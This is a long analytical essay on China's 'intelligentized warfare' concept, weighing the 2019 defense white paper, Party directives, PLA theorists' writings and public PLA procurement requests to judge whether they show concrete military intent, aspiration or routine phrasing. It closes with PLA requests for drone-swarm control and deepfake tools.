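# China's "intelligentized warfare" doctrine and what it shows about military intent

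## What the 2019 defense white paper and Party directives say

"Intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争) is the term China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), uses for a future form of war in which artificial intelligence matters as much as information networks do now. PLA writers took up the idea around 2016, and Chinese leaders have put versions of it into Communist Party documents since 2017. Foreign analysts disagree about how to interpret this language. Some take it as evidence of concrete plans, with the United States and Taiwan as the likely targets. Others think the PLA knows it is behind and hopes AI will help it catch up. Still others consider it mostly standard Party phrasing, because officials repeat a slogan widely once the leader has used it.

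The PLA divides its modernization into three stages. Mechanization gives the force tanks, warships and aircraft. Informatization (信息化) links them through sensors, networks and data. Intelligentization (智能化, zhinenghua) builds AI and autonomy into weapons, command and support. Elsa Kania, a China specialist at the Center for a New American Security, pointed out in The Diplomat in July 2019 that the PLA has to pursue all three at once because some of its units are much further along than others.

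A new label for war deserves some attention, even when it takes up only half a sentence, because Chinese leaders have renamed the form of war before and changed their strategy along with it. Masaaki Yatsuzuka traced these changes in a 2019 commentary for NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defense ministry. After studying the American campaign in the Gulf War, the PLA prepared for "local wars under high-tech conditions". Under Xi Jinping's predecessor, Hu Jintao, it prepared for local wars "under conditions of informatization".

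Two PLA ideas about how to win also recur throughout the debate. System destruction warfare is the theory that a force wins by paralyzing an enemy's sensors, communications and command, without having to destroy its whole army. Multi-domain precision warfare is an operational concept with a similar logic and a specific role for AI. According to the US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), a single network of sensors and command posts gathers information from every domain, and AI and big-data tools sort it quickly. Commanders then use the result to find weak points in the American "operational system" and use joint forces against them. PLA writers began to discuss the concept in 2021.

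### Which Chinese texts carry authority

How much any of this language proves depends on who issued it. Directives from the Party and from the Central Military Commission (CMC), the body under Xi that commands the PLA, are the strongest evidence. They include Party congress reports and five-year plans. They also include the military strategic guidelines, in which the CMC sets out what threats the PLA should prepare for and how, and the operational regulations, the nearest Chinese equivalent of doctrine. Kania noted in China Brief's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"* that the PLA publishes neither the guidelines nor the regulations, so outsiders cannot read the most binding documents.

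Defense white papers rank lower, and the government writes them for foreigners. Dennis Blasko, who spent years as a US Army attaché in Beijing, described them in *Steady as She Goes* (2019) as a mix of policy, propaganda and description. Different organizations draft the chapters, officials vet the whole, and the result is what the Party "wants the world to know". Blasko also expected Chinese officers to repeat the contents to foreign visitors and add little. A white paper is therefore a reliable guide to the official line but a much weaker guide to war plans.

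Textbooks from the PLA's academies rank next in authority. They show what the institution teaches its officers, but nobody has to carry them out. Articles by individual officers rank lowest. In *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革*, published in the PLA's newspaper, Zhang and Meng (2026) describe how commanders will think in an intelligentized war, but their views commit no one else.

### What each reading predicts

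If the language expresses concrete intent, meaning that the PLA has committed itself to a definite use of AI, high-level texts should name missions, opponents, units or deadlines, and orders and money should follow. If the language is aspiration, the same texts should emphasize the gap with stronger militaries, set distant goals and include instructions for officers to study the problem. If it is routine, the phrases should recur from one document to the next with little change, whatever the PLA is doing.

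How firmly a text commits the PLA is a separate question from whether the PLA's aim is aggressive, though analysts often merge the two. A government may commit itself to an AI program with a budget and a deadline purely to deter an attack, while an officer with no authority may write eagerly about striking first. Evidence that Beijing is serious about AI therefore does not show by itself what it wants the AI for.

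### The 2019 white paper

The phrase that foreigners quote most often, "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", comes from *China's National Defense in the New Era*, a white paper that China's State Council Information Office released on July 24, 2019. It appears in a passage on international military competition, just after a sentence on the global trend toward precise, stealthy and unmanned weapons. A few lines earlier, the government accuses the United States of pursuing "absolute military superiority". The phrase describes a general change in warfare, and the paper does not link it to any specific Chinese weapon, unit, opponent or date.

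A chapter later, in a list of tasks, the government calls on the PLA to integrate mechanization and informatization and to "speed up the development of intelligent military".

That English is stilted because the translators avoided the word "intelligentization", the literal translation of 智能化. Kania translated the instruction as a call to "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". Kania preferred the clumsy literal version because it keeps the link with mechanization and informatization, which have the same suffix in Chinese. An "intelligent military" also sounds like a finished product, whereas intelligentization is a process that can continue for decades without anyone having to declare it complete.

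Smaller differences fit the same pattern. In Kania's translation, the form of war is "accelerating" toward informatized warfare, but the official English omits "accelerating". The government also warns of "technology surprise" in its English version, while Kania translates the Chinese phrase (技术突袭) as "technology surprise attacks". The Chinese text is more urgent and expresses more concern that a stronger opponent will strike with something new, but it contains no plan that the translators left out.

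The government expressed the same worry about the PLA itself, writing that as of 2019 the force had yet to finish mechanizing, urgently needed better informatization, and "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries". Blasko noted that Chinese-language media often judge the PLA more harshly, which makes it less likely that the government was understating its strength for foreign readers. He also found that no earlier white paper had identified the gap so specifically. This admission is the document's strongest support for reading the doctrine as an aspiration. Yatsuzuka likewise saw China as following other countries, since Chinese discussions of intelligent warfare often cited American and Russian programs as precedents.

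In the white paper, the government repeated its long-standing formula of "active defense". It promised that "we will not attack unless we are attacked", but also called for a "unity of strategic defense and offense at operational and tactical levels". China says, in effect, that it would not start a war but that its commanders may take the offensive in fighting one. Kania described this as an offensive approach at the operational level. In 2025 the Pentagon went further and included preemptive action in its description. The promise therefore depends on what Beijing counts as an attack, and Kania thought its idea of defense was elastic. For example, the government used the white paper to justify military construction on disputed islands in the South China Sea as a deployment of "necessary defensive capabilities".

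The Taiwan passage is blunter. "We make no promise to renounce the use of force," the government wrote, aiming the warning at separatists and at the "interference of external forces", which Kania and Blasko both took to mean the United States. Blasko counted the refusal among the general principles Beijing had held for years. The passage is the most threatening part of the document and offers some evidence about whether China might fight over Taiwan, but that evidence has nothing to do with AI or intelligentization.

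Specialists at the time disagreed about how much the AI phrase mattered. Blasko's long review never mentions intelligent warfare and concludes that Chinese strategy had not changed in any major way. Yatsuzuka argued that the phrase could not have reached a defense white paper unless the PLA had formed "a certain level of consensus" on preparing for such a war, and suspected that the CMC had adopted a new strategic guideline around January 2019 with intelligent warfare in mind. Kania, writing the same summer, suggested only that the PLA might someday revise its guidelines in that direction. Outsiders cannot settle whether it had already done so while the guideline stays secret. The specialists disagree less on the rest than they seem to, because officers can agree that a new kind of war is coming and still have no new strategy for it.

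### From the 2017 Party Congress to July 2026

The white paper, a document for foreigners, repeated nearly word for word an order Xi had given two years earlier. At the 19th Party Congress in the fall of 2017, Xi called for "speeding up development of intelligent military", and Yatsuzuka found that Chinese debate on the subject suddenly picked up afterward. So far, this is how routine language spreads from a leader to other writers and then into official documents.

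In October 2020, the Party meeting that drew up the 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, also announced a goal for 2027, the PLA's hundredth anniversary. The Pentagon quotes the accompanying call to "accelerate the integrated development of mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization". This made intelligentization part of the main program. A year earlier, the government had asked the PLA to integrate the first two and to speed up intelligentization separately.

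At the 2022 Party Congress, the leadership told the PLA to "study and grasp the characteristics and patterns of informationized and intelligent warfare". The leadership would have had little reason to give the PLA this research assignment if it already had a worked-out way of fighting with AI, though it could have had one in secret.

Guo (2026), in *国防支出首提"智能化"*, a report for the state-run *Global Times*, quotes the Party's October 2025 proposal for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The Party again called for faster integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization, using the same words as five years before. Judging by the plan texts alone, the routine reading is probably the best one.

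In March 2026 Zhang Xiaogang, spokesman for the military delegation to China's legislature, presented the year's defense spending. Guo reported that the list of priorities put intelligentization next to mechanization and informatization for the first time. A budget priority is a firmer commitment than a slogan, though less firm than a named program. Purchasing records are a better test of what the PLA buys. The Chinese military commentator Zhang Junshe told Guo that mechanization was basically complete and informatization well advanced, but that work on intelligentization had only just started.

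Xi went further on July 30, 2026, at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body. He wanted the PLA to "gradually establish an intelligent military system", according to the official English of Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). Varma (2026), in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*, gives the verb as "gradually build". The Chinese is 逐步构建智能化军事体系, which again contains 智能化, so "intelligentized military system" would be closer. The official English also makes this system the purpose of two other tasks, the military use of unmanned intelligent technology and the development of the PLA's information network, whereas Xinhua's Chinese text lists the three side by side.

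The setting gives the remark some weight, since CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes the topics of these study sessions as a weathervane for the leadership's top priorities. But the topic that day was military modernization as a whole, and the intelligentized system took up one clause. Xi dealt first with the Party's control of the army and the fight against corruption. Reuters followed the same order in *China's Xi urges deeper anti-graft fight in military, Xinhua reports* (2026), putting the AI line second. The word "gradually" also counts against the idea of an imminent plan.

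The wording on intelligentization became more binding between 2017 and 2026, though less than a string of quotations can suggest. In 2017 Xi asked the PLA to speed up intelligentization. By 2026 it was in two five-year plans and in the spending priorities, and Xi was describing a system for the PLA to build. All of this commits the PLA to building a capability, but none of the quoted lines specifies a mission for AI, an enemy to use it against, or a date by which the system has to work. The 2027 goal comes closest to a deadline, but the goal is only to "accelerate," so it would be hard to show that the PLA had missed it.

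Intelligentized warfare is a "doctrine" only in a loose sense. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, found no published official guidance on it as of 2024. Because the PLA is secretive, this absence proves little by itself. But the Pentagon, which has sources beyond published texts, also wrote in December 2025 that the PLA "is still developing" the theory, doctrine and operational concepts for such a war. The PLA updates its doctrine slowly. Its current joint doctrine, which dates from November 2020 and is labeled "trial", replaced texts from 1999.

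### How the Pentagon reads these texts

The US Department of Defense has reported to Congress on China's military for twenty-five years, and it has long attributed aims to China that go beyond those in Chinese texts. Blasko compared the goals in the 2019 white paper with the Pentagon's list of Chinese goals from the same year. They nearly matched, but the Pentagon's list ended with an ambition to become "the preeminent power in the Indo-Pacific region". Beijing officially denies seeking hegemony. Blasko granted that China might become preeminent anyway if the United States and its allies pulled back, but that is a forecast about power that the Pentagon could not have taken from anything Beijing had published.

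Later editions discussed AI in more detail. According to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs*, officials described PLA interest in using language models to produce deepfakes in the 2024 report. Chinese military researchers had complained that they lacked staff who knew foreign languages and cultures well enough to write convincing material. The following year, officials judged that Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones and could help the PLA with cyber operations, decision support and influence campaigns.

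The latest edition of the Pentagon's annual report on China, released on December 23, 2025, opens with an unusually mild account of American aims. "We do not seek to strangle, dominate, or humiliate China," officials wrote in the preface. They called it "logical" that China's military power would grow with its wealth. A year earlier, the Pentagon had called China a "pacing challenge", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon's annual report on China prioritizes 'deterrence' over 'confrontation'*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon says China's nuclear warhead growth slows, commits to stabilizing tensions* (2025) also reported a more conciliatory approach.

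Pentagon officials did not soften their account of Chinese aims to match. In the executive summary, they tied the PLA to an ambition to displace the United States as the world's most powerful nation, and wrote that Beijing wants to have, by the end of 2027, a force that could "fight and win a war on Taiwan". In *A self-defeating China report from the Pentagon*, published in the state-run *China Daily*, Meng, Xu-Pan and Gao (2025) complained of "two voices". They had a point about tone, but Washington can disclaim hostile aims of its own and still suspect Beijing's.

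Very little of that suspicion rests on AI. Officials based the Taiwan judgment on three capabilities that the PLA has linked to 2027: winning a war with acceptable losses, holding off the United States, partly with nuclear weapons, and keeping other countries from joining in. They also cited exercises around the island and the absence of "peaceful unification" from several high-profile Chinese statements in 2024 and 2025. The executive summary mentions AI once, in a closing sentence on technology that also covers biotechnology and hypersonic missiles. The passage on intelligentized warfare is in the last chapter, under "special topics". In *Latest Pentagon Report* (2026), Andrew Erickson, a professor at the US Naval War College, named the Taiwan-focused deadline as part of the edition's overriding theme and did not discuss AI. He also counted only 100 pages, down from 182 the year before,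 so the thin coverage of AI may partly reflect cuts to the report.

Only the Pentagon's account of multi-domain precision warfare links AI to a named opponent. It says the PLA wants to use AI to find weaknesses in American forces for a possible war with the United States. That is specific about the enemy and fairly specific about the use. But the Pentagon traces the concept to PLA writings, not to a published order, and most militaries plan how they would fight their strongest rival without having decided to start a war.

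The inference about Taiwan is also weaker than the executive summary suggests. In the body of the report, officials wrote that "strategic decisive victory" *likely* requires the ability to prevail at acceptable cost, and that the PLA *probably* has a Taiwan war with American involvement in mind. The executive summary omits both hedges. Officials also recorded that Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office had since reaffirmed peaceful unification as basic policy. They best document a capability that the PLA is supposed to have by a certain date. The Chinese statements about intelligent warfare do not help to answer whether Xi would use it.

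## What PLA theorists write and how Western analysts read them

The Party has ordered the PLA to speed up intelligentization without specifying how to fight an intelligentized war. PLA officers, academy researchers and defense engineers have tried to work this out in journals and newspapers, mostly in Chinese. Their articles are not binding, but they are far more detailed than the official texts. Researchers at CSET argued for reading them because high-level plans are "poor indicators" of how AI develops in practice, and because skeptics can dismiss Beijing's public statements as "cheap talk".

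### From faster decisions to a battlefield "singularity"

The theorists start from the problem that informatization gave commanders many more sensors, which produced more data than their staffs could sort. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania 2017), an early survey of Chinese-language sources, found PLA writers describing this as a "bottleneck". They expect AI to clear it by combining data from different sensors, picking out targets and proposing plans. They often describe the benefit in terms of the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), the American colonel John Boyd's model of decision-making. A force that gets through the loop faster can act while its opponent is still responding to the previous move.

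Once machines do the observing and much of the planning, the officer who has to read and approve their proposals becomes the slowest part of the decision loop. Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College wrote in 2016 that a battlefield "singularity" was coming, when the human mind could no longer keep up with the pace of combat. After that point, a commander who insisted on approving every strike would lose to an opponent who didn't.

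The theorists therefore want to change the human's role. A person "in the loop" approves each decision before the machine acts. A person "on the loop" supervises and can step in, but the machine does not wait for permission. Some writers go further and describe machines that fight without supervision, with people "out of the loop".

PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, was still publishing this argument in November 2026. Sheng, Liang and Song (2026), in *把握作战体系智能化演进特征*, expect humans to move from approving decisions (in the loop) to supervising them (on the loop), and say they may eventually end up outside the loop. Commanders would write the rules of engagement and the limits of each system's authority in advance, and large numbers of "micro-decision centers" would then act on those rules by themselves. They still call the human the final arbiter, which is hard to reconcile with a human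 outside the loop during a fast engagement, since that person can only set the rules beforehand or judge the results afterward.

The theorists' case for speed is strongest for tasks like air defense and shipborne missile defense, which Kania noted were already highly automated. A crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. Commanders usually have much longer to decide whether to open a campaign or widen a war, and a hasty mistake could be disastrous, so the case for speed does not carry over easily to those decisions.

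Much of the PLA's early enthusiasm for AI came from a March 2016 match in which Google's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. PLA institutions held seminars on the match, and *China Military Science*, the journal of the Academy of Military Science, published a summary of one. In August the CMC's Joint Staff Department cited AlphaGo as a demonstration of AI's "tremendous potential" in command and planning. One commentary that Kania quotes compares the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. Unlike a commander, though, a Go player can see the whole board, and AlphaGo could practice against itself as often as its designers liked. PLA researchers pointed out that they had trouble getting enough data on their own forces, let alone on an enemy's.

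Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi presented AI as a chance to get ahead. His views matter more than an essayist's because he directed the CMC's Science and Technology Commission. In 2017 he warned that "whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted" and urged the PLA to seize the opportunity for 弯道超车, "overtaking on the curve". The image is of a driver passing the car in front on a bend, so Liu was expressing ambition while also admitting that the PLA trailed. Kania's translation, "change paradigms", loses that image.

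Nine years later, Zhang Xicheng (2026) used the phrase as a warning. In *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先*, he told readers of PLA Daily that a military that falls even slightly behind in the new technologies will find it hard to get another chance to overtake on the curve. He wrote that equipment that cannot share data is only a scattering of high-tech ornaments. He also complained that some units had received new equipment but still planned operations out of habit, using intelligent platforms with the mindset of mechanized war.

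The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's National Defense University, also treats intelligentized warfare as the form war is moving toward.

### What the PLA borrowed from the Pentagon

Many of these ideas are American. In the mid-2010s the Pentagon pursued a "Third Offset" strategy to preserve the US military's lead through AI, robotics and autonomy. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, said its building blocks included learning machines, human-machine teams and autonomous weapons. Kania found that PLA researchers had followed the strategy closely and had similar priorities. They wanted intelligent unmanned weapons, decision aids for commanders, and ways to extend soldiers' stamina and skills. They had also adapted their terms for human-machine cooperation from American writing, often without defining them clearly. The distinction between "in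 the loop" and "on the loop" also came from the United States.

PLA writers paid particular attention to Deep Green, a program that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran in the mid-2000s. DARPA wanted software that would generate possible plans for a commander, compare them and predict how each would turn out. Major General Hu Xiaofeng, who led work on computerized war games at China's National Defense University, studied the program closely. Liu Zhong's team at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) had been working on its own command system since 2006. Chinese media reported that by December 2015 the team had given a version to some units, at least as an experiment, and called it an "external brain" for commanders. Kania could find little information on what it did.

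This borrowing makes it harder to infer aggression from the theorists' vocabulary. Deep Green's stated purpose was to "keep the enemy firmly inside our decision cycle". An American program can have that goal without being evidence of a plan to attack China, so a Chinese officer writing the same thing is not evidence of a plan to attack anyone either. The borrowing fits better with the fear Kania found in PLA writing that a new "generational gap" would open between the PLA and the US military. The PLA had struggled to keep up with the previous revolution, in information technology, and did not want to repeat the experience.

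Still, a copied capability is as useful in an attack as an original one. The PLA also has its own tradition, which is more specific about targets. Since the 1990s it has developed "trump card" weapons against weak points in American forces, and Kania expected it to use AI the same way, for instance by sending swarms of drones to overwhelm the defenses of aircraft carriers. An exhibit in China's Military Museum showed such a swarm attacking a carrier. The exhibit shows which opponent its designers had in mind, though it is hardly an operational plan. It doesn't show who would have started the war, since the PLA would want to stop American carriers whether China had attacked Taiwan or was defending itself.

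PLA theorists still learn from the United States. In a June article for PLA Daily, *洞悉智能时代军事教育之变*, Yang, Shi and Zhang (2026) described eight ways AI was changing military education. They illustrated six with American examples, one with a British example and one with a Slovenian example.

### Kania's forecast about human control

*Battlefield Singularity* is best known for suggesting that the PLA might be readier than the US military to take humans out of the loop. Kania based this partly on Chinese theorists' open discussion of the possibility and partly on how little they had written about legal and ethical limits. Another reason was the PLA's command culture, in which senior officers often distrusted their subordinates and sometimes bypassed intermediate officers to control units directly, a practice known as "skip-echelon command". Such officers might welcome software that let them rely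 less on people.

Kania also noted that the same culture could have the opposite effect, since commanders who won't delegate to their subordinates may not want to delegate to machines either. The PLA is the Party's army, and the Party might see an unpredictable system as a threat to its authority. Tencent had recently shut down two chatbots after they called the Party "corrupt and incompetent". On balance, Kania thought it unlikely that the PLA would move to "full" autonomy soon.

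Readers can easily miss how tentative the forecast was because several of its qualifications are in footnotes. Kania wrote there that the PLA did not appear to have a formal AI strategy, that it had no "coherent, consensus set of ideas or theories" on AI in warfare, and that its officers probably disagreed about taking humans out of the loop. The main text describes the PLA as in the "early stages of speculation and experimentation". The forecast is therefore much stronger evidence of what some Chinese officers were willing to consider in 2017 than of what the PLA had decided.

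Kania later paid more attention to hardware in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020), which found that the weapons China advertised as "autonomous" or "intelligentized" had so far built on its existing strengths in drones and missiles. They therefore looked more like the next step in existing programs than a sudden break, though it was difficult to tell how sophisticated they were.

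By 2021 Kania was arguing more firmly that the PLA wanted to overtake the US military as well as equal it, and still expected the PLA's approach to differ from the American one. The evidence on human control remained mixed. Kania cautioned that Chen's article was neither official nor entirely authoritative, though similar views appeared elsewhere, and that some Chinese military writers were more skeptical.

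Other analysts also thought the PLA was still working out its ideas. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021) described the Chinese military as "now conceptualizing" the future battlefield. CNA, a research organization that works for the US military, nevertheless advised American forces to start preparing for a PLA made more effective by AI. That advice is sensible whatever China intends, because an opponent's capabilities matter to military planners even when they don't know its plans.

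### Testing the forecast against 130 articles

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) provides the best available check on Kania's forecast. Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at CSET, searched a large Chinese academic database for papers from 2020 to 2022, read 130 articles on military AI in full, and then concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or using it. PLA-affiliated authors wrote 20 of these, people in the defense industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. Authors with other affiliations, or none listed, wrote the remaining 11.

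Many of these authors did not trust the technology. They worried that nobody could explain why a neural network had reached a decision, that an enemy could fool it with manipulated inputs, and that it could not tell combatants from civilians. Some feared that commanders would lose control of AI systems and that a war would start or escalate as a result. Others warned against using poorly understood algorithms in nuclear command or early warning. The US Defense Department has expressed much the same concerns, and Bresnick presented these authors' doubts as a correction to some American accounts of Chinese thinking.

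The authors also acknowledged the PLA's practical problems. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the military still kept some of its data on paper and seldom digitized it. China had not fought a war in more than four decades, so it had little combat data to train its systems on, and exercises were a poor substitute. Researchers at a Tsinghua University laboratory described Chinese military intelligentization as "still in its infancy" compared with that of other powers. Bresnick thought this was probably an overstatement, but most of the experts also believed the United States was ahead.

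These findings weaken the forecast in one respect. Kania relied partly on the scarcity of Chinese discussion about the limits of military AI, but that discussion clearly existed by 2020–2022. One of Bresnick's seven categories of papers covered moral, ethical and legal questions.

But these writers generally favored developing the new systems, which they saw as the PLA's best chance of winning a future war, and recommended better data, testing and standards. Bresnick mentions "at least one expert" who explicitly urged caution in applying military AI. Someone who objects to autonomous weapons because they are unreliable may stop objecting once the weapons become reliable. Nearly all the articles also predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so some of the technical complaints may be out of date. But Sheng, Liang and Song raised the concern about unexplainable systems again in 2026 and proposed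 that a system with low confidence in its own output should hand the decision to a person.

The sample has weaknesses too. Bresnick's search combined terms for AI and machine learning with "deterrence", "nuclear weapons", "strategic stability" and "weapon". Authors who write about strategic stability are likely to worry about it, so the search probably turned up more concern about escalation than a broader one would have. Most of the 59 papers expressed such concern, but Bresnick had selected them because they discussed obstacles, so they cannot show what most PLA officers think. Bresnick also counted recommendations as evidence of shortcomings, on the assumption that authors might avoid criticizing the PLA directly. This is reasonable, but an engineer may call for better sensors only to get funding for them.

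Bresnick acknowledged other limits. Many of the authors had no access to secret programs, those with access could not discuss them, and outsiders don't know whether commanders read any of this work. Authors may also censor themselves, and the state may remove articles. Censorship probably makes the published criticism more significant, since writing it carries some risk. But the sample could overstate that criticism if editors favor articles about the dangers of AI because they make China look responsible.

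### What the articles can show about the leadership

Paul Scharre, who wrote the preface to Kania's 2017 report, argued in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) that data, computing hardware, talent and institutions would decide the AI competition between China and the United States. He also warned that rivalry could lead both to neglect safety. The articles Bresnick read described problems in all four areas, including records kept on paper, weak testing standards, limited computing power and staffing. On this view, the PLA's theories matter less than whether it can digitize its records and test its software.

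*'Smart' warfare and China–U.S. stability* (Qi 2022), a paper in a Peking University journal, likewise treats the change as one both militaries are going through, with similar hopes for better intelligence and command. Patrick Cronin and Pinshan Lai suggested in 2026 that military AI serves China as a form of strategic insurance. This fits the evidence that PLA writers are anxious about falling behind, since people insure against what they fear. It would not rule out aggression, because a government that feels insured may take more risks.

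PLA writers continued to give reasons for both hope and alarm in the second half of 2026. In an August report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*, Sizov (2026) described two articles from *China Military Science*. In one, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, the head of the PLA's Army Engineering University, wanted algorithms to produce the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. Zhu strongly emphasized cognitive warfare, which targets what enemy leaders, troops and publics think and feel. He also argued that China could gain a large strategic advantage from a fairly small investment and use that advantage for deterrence. In the other, researchers from Zhu's university and NUDT proposed a more modest role for algorithms, helping commanders process information and draw up plans.

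In October, PLA Daily published *把握军事智能化发展时与势*, an article on trends in military intelligentization that opens with Friedrich Engels's claim that new technology changes how armies fight, often against their commanders' will. The quotation helps explain why so many PLA writers describe intelligentized warfare as inevitable. They work in a Marxist tradition of seeing technology as the force that determines tactics, so an officer can predict that machines will take over the fighting without recommending it, and Western readers are mistaken when they treat such a prediction as a plan.

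This literature shows what PLA officers assume about future war, whom they measure themselves against and which problems they consider unsolved. Officers writing in official journals disagree widely about how much control to give machines, so Xi probably has not settled the question, though he could have done so in secret. The articles cannot show which proposals the leadership has accepted, even when many officers repeat the same idea.

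Theorists were writing about intelligentization in 2016, and Xi included it in his Party congress report the following year. But their more alarming ideas, the battlefield singularity and the removal of humans from the loop, do not appear in the Party's published statements on intelligentization quoted earlier, including the account of Xi's remarks in July 2026. Their absence is weak evidence of restraint, because such statements are short and rarely go into how the PLA would fight. A rule on when a machine may fire without human approval would more likely be in the PLA's operational regulations, which are secret.

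## What the PLA asks companies to build

Purchasing records are a better test of PLA doctrine than speeches. When a PLA unit wants to buy something, it publishes a request for proposal (RFP), a notice that describes the product and invites bids. The notice has to be more precise than an officer's prediction of a battlefield singularity in PLA Daily, and Chinese engineers have to be able to build what it describes. The unit also expects to pay for the product, and it has little reason to posture for foreigners because it is writing for vendors.

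Researchers outside China see only the public procurement notices, which exclude classified contracts. The largest collection so far contains no requests for major weapons. A request for proposals shows that a unit wanted something. The PLA publishes an award notice after choosing a vendor, which shows that it agreed to buy something. Neither document shows whether the product worked or whether troops ever used it.

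### The 2020 baseline

In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) provided the first baseline for the PLA's AI purchasing. They found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment among more than 66,000 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defense companies had published in 2020. AI accounted for about 1.9 percent of the public contracts that the PLA awarded between April and November. This share is higher than 343 out of 66,000 because it counts only awarded contracts. They estimated that the PLA was probably spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the US military.

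The main uses were intelligence analysis, predicting when equipment would need maintenance, information warfare, and helping autonomous vehicles navigate and recognize targets. Any large military would want most of these. But CSET also found PLA units and laboratories working on underwater vehicles and surveillance, an area where the United States had long been ahead, and on ways to jam American sensors. The PLA regarded the United States as a "strong enemy" (强敌).

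The same study found that some PLA officers had serious reservations about lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which select and attack targets without further human action. It also found that laboratories affiliated with the PLA were researching target recognition and fire control, which such weapons would need. The officers' doubts had not stopped this research, but the research doesn't prove that the PLA had decided to build LAWS, because a human gunner can use the same software.

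### Nine thousand requests

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers a much larger set of over 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets, and many gave contractors only three to six months. The paper concludes that the PLA was trying out many prototypes without expecting much from any one of them.

The prices of awarded contracts support this. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years. The 2,090 that included a price were worth $535.5 million in total, an average of about $256,000 each. The total is also far below the $1.6 billion a year estimated in 2021, so either most of the spending is missing from the public notices or the estimate was too high.

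The requests mostly concern areas where the United States is strong, especially at sea. PLA units wanted software that could recognize submarines from sonar data, help torpedoes home in on their targets, and produce three-dimensional images of small underwater objects. They also wanted predictions of water temperature and salinity, which affect sonar. American submarines are harder to detect than Chinese ones and could be important in a war over Taiwan, so Probasco and colleagues interpreted these requests as an attempt to offset that advantage. They acknowledged that fishing fleets and oceanographers use much of the same data, and said they assumed a military purpose because the customer was the PLA. This assumption is safe for torpedo software but less certain for forecasts of fog and tides.

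The evidence on space is more ambiguous. Some units wanted algorithms for working out a satellite's orbit and orientation, which would help in attacking it. But these RFPs were unusually short and did not always make clear whether "algorithm" meant AI or ordinary orbital mechanics. The Chinese word for "target" (目标) can also mean an object that a sensor detects. A request for tools to detect and interfere with satellite communications is harder to explain as harmless.

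The US military divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing its location and identity, tracking it, choosing a weapon, striking, and assessing the damage. Most of the PLA's targeting requests concerned the first three steps. The decision to fire comes later, so these requests are poor evidence of whether the PLA would let a machine make that decision.

The PLA also asked for software to help commanders make decisions, including systems that would read news and social media to predict unrest abroad. One reason it wants this help is that it has long complained of "five incapables" among its officers. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the think tank RAND (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), lists these as trouble judging a situation, understanding superiors' intent, making decisions, deploying forces and handling surprises.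 An army that buys software for this reason is trying to fix a weakness, though the software could make it more willing to fight if it comes to trust the results.

Much of the collection is mundane. One unit wanted more than 1,000 cameras and 130 pairs of translation glasses for a security system. Others wanted to check phones, possibly their own soldiers', for signs of gambling. The figure of 9,000 includes virtual reality, data storage and factory automation, because the authors counted anything that supports AI or autonomous technology. They used keywords and a language model to pick out the documents, then read a large subset themselves. They did not count requests by task, so the "emphasis" on American advantages is their judgment. The RFPs are no longer online and the authors withheld references to individual documents, which makes that judgment hard to check.

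### Eighty aircraft at 200 miles

One unit wanted a system that could control more than 80 "airborne assets" at the same time, over distances of more than 200 miles.

The unit specified a number, a range and a function, and was looking for someone to build the system, as one would expect if the PLA had concrete plans. The range is enough to reach Taiwan from the Chinese coast, about 100 miles across the strait. But it would also suit patrols over the South China Sea or the border with India, and Probasco and colleagues do not report that the unit named a place or an opponent. They note that this kind of control can be used for surveillance as well as missile attacks.

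The request also fits the aspirational reading, because a unit that already had such a system would not need to advertise for one. The goal was plausible. In January 2026 Chinese state television reported that NUDT researchers were testing software that let one person control more than 200 drones, which flew in formation and divided reconnaissance tasks among themselves. Wang and colleagues, who describe the broadcast, still consider swarms a technology in development. Controlling 80 drones from 200 miles away while an enemy jams the signal is much harder than flying 200 in a test.

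The routine reading fits the request least well, since nobody copies a specification like this from a Party speech. A unit may still have made the request partly because its superiors had made intelligentization a priority and it needed AI projects to show them. Drone swarms are an obvious choice, and other militaries are pursuing them too. Even so, someone had to work out what the system should do. The PLA was most likely serious about developing a capability it did not yet have, but the request does not show whether it would use that capability to attack Taiwan, deter the United States or watch a border.

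### Deepfakes and psychological targeting

The PLA also buys tools it could use without a war. These are for cognitive domain operations, the PLA's concept for waging the cognitive warfare that Zhu Xiaoqian emphasized. Chinese military theorists include peacetime campaigns in this concept, such as attempts to weaken alliances or convince people in Taiwan that resistance would be futile.

In one request for proposals, a unit asked for an "intelligent deepfake system" that would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. It would let operators search the samples, put new faces on people in videos, and generate whole scenes with sound. Another unit wanted a language model to gather "cognitive domain information" from across the internet and analyze the people it might try to influence. A third wanted to simulate social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving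 away secrets or access. Another request was for a platform that would map online communities and show how a message spreads through them.

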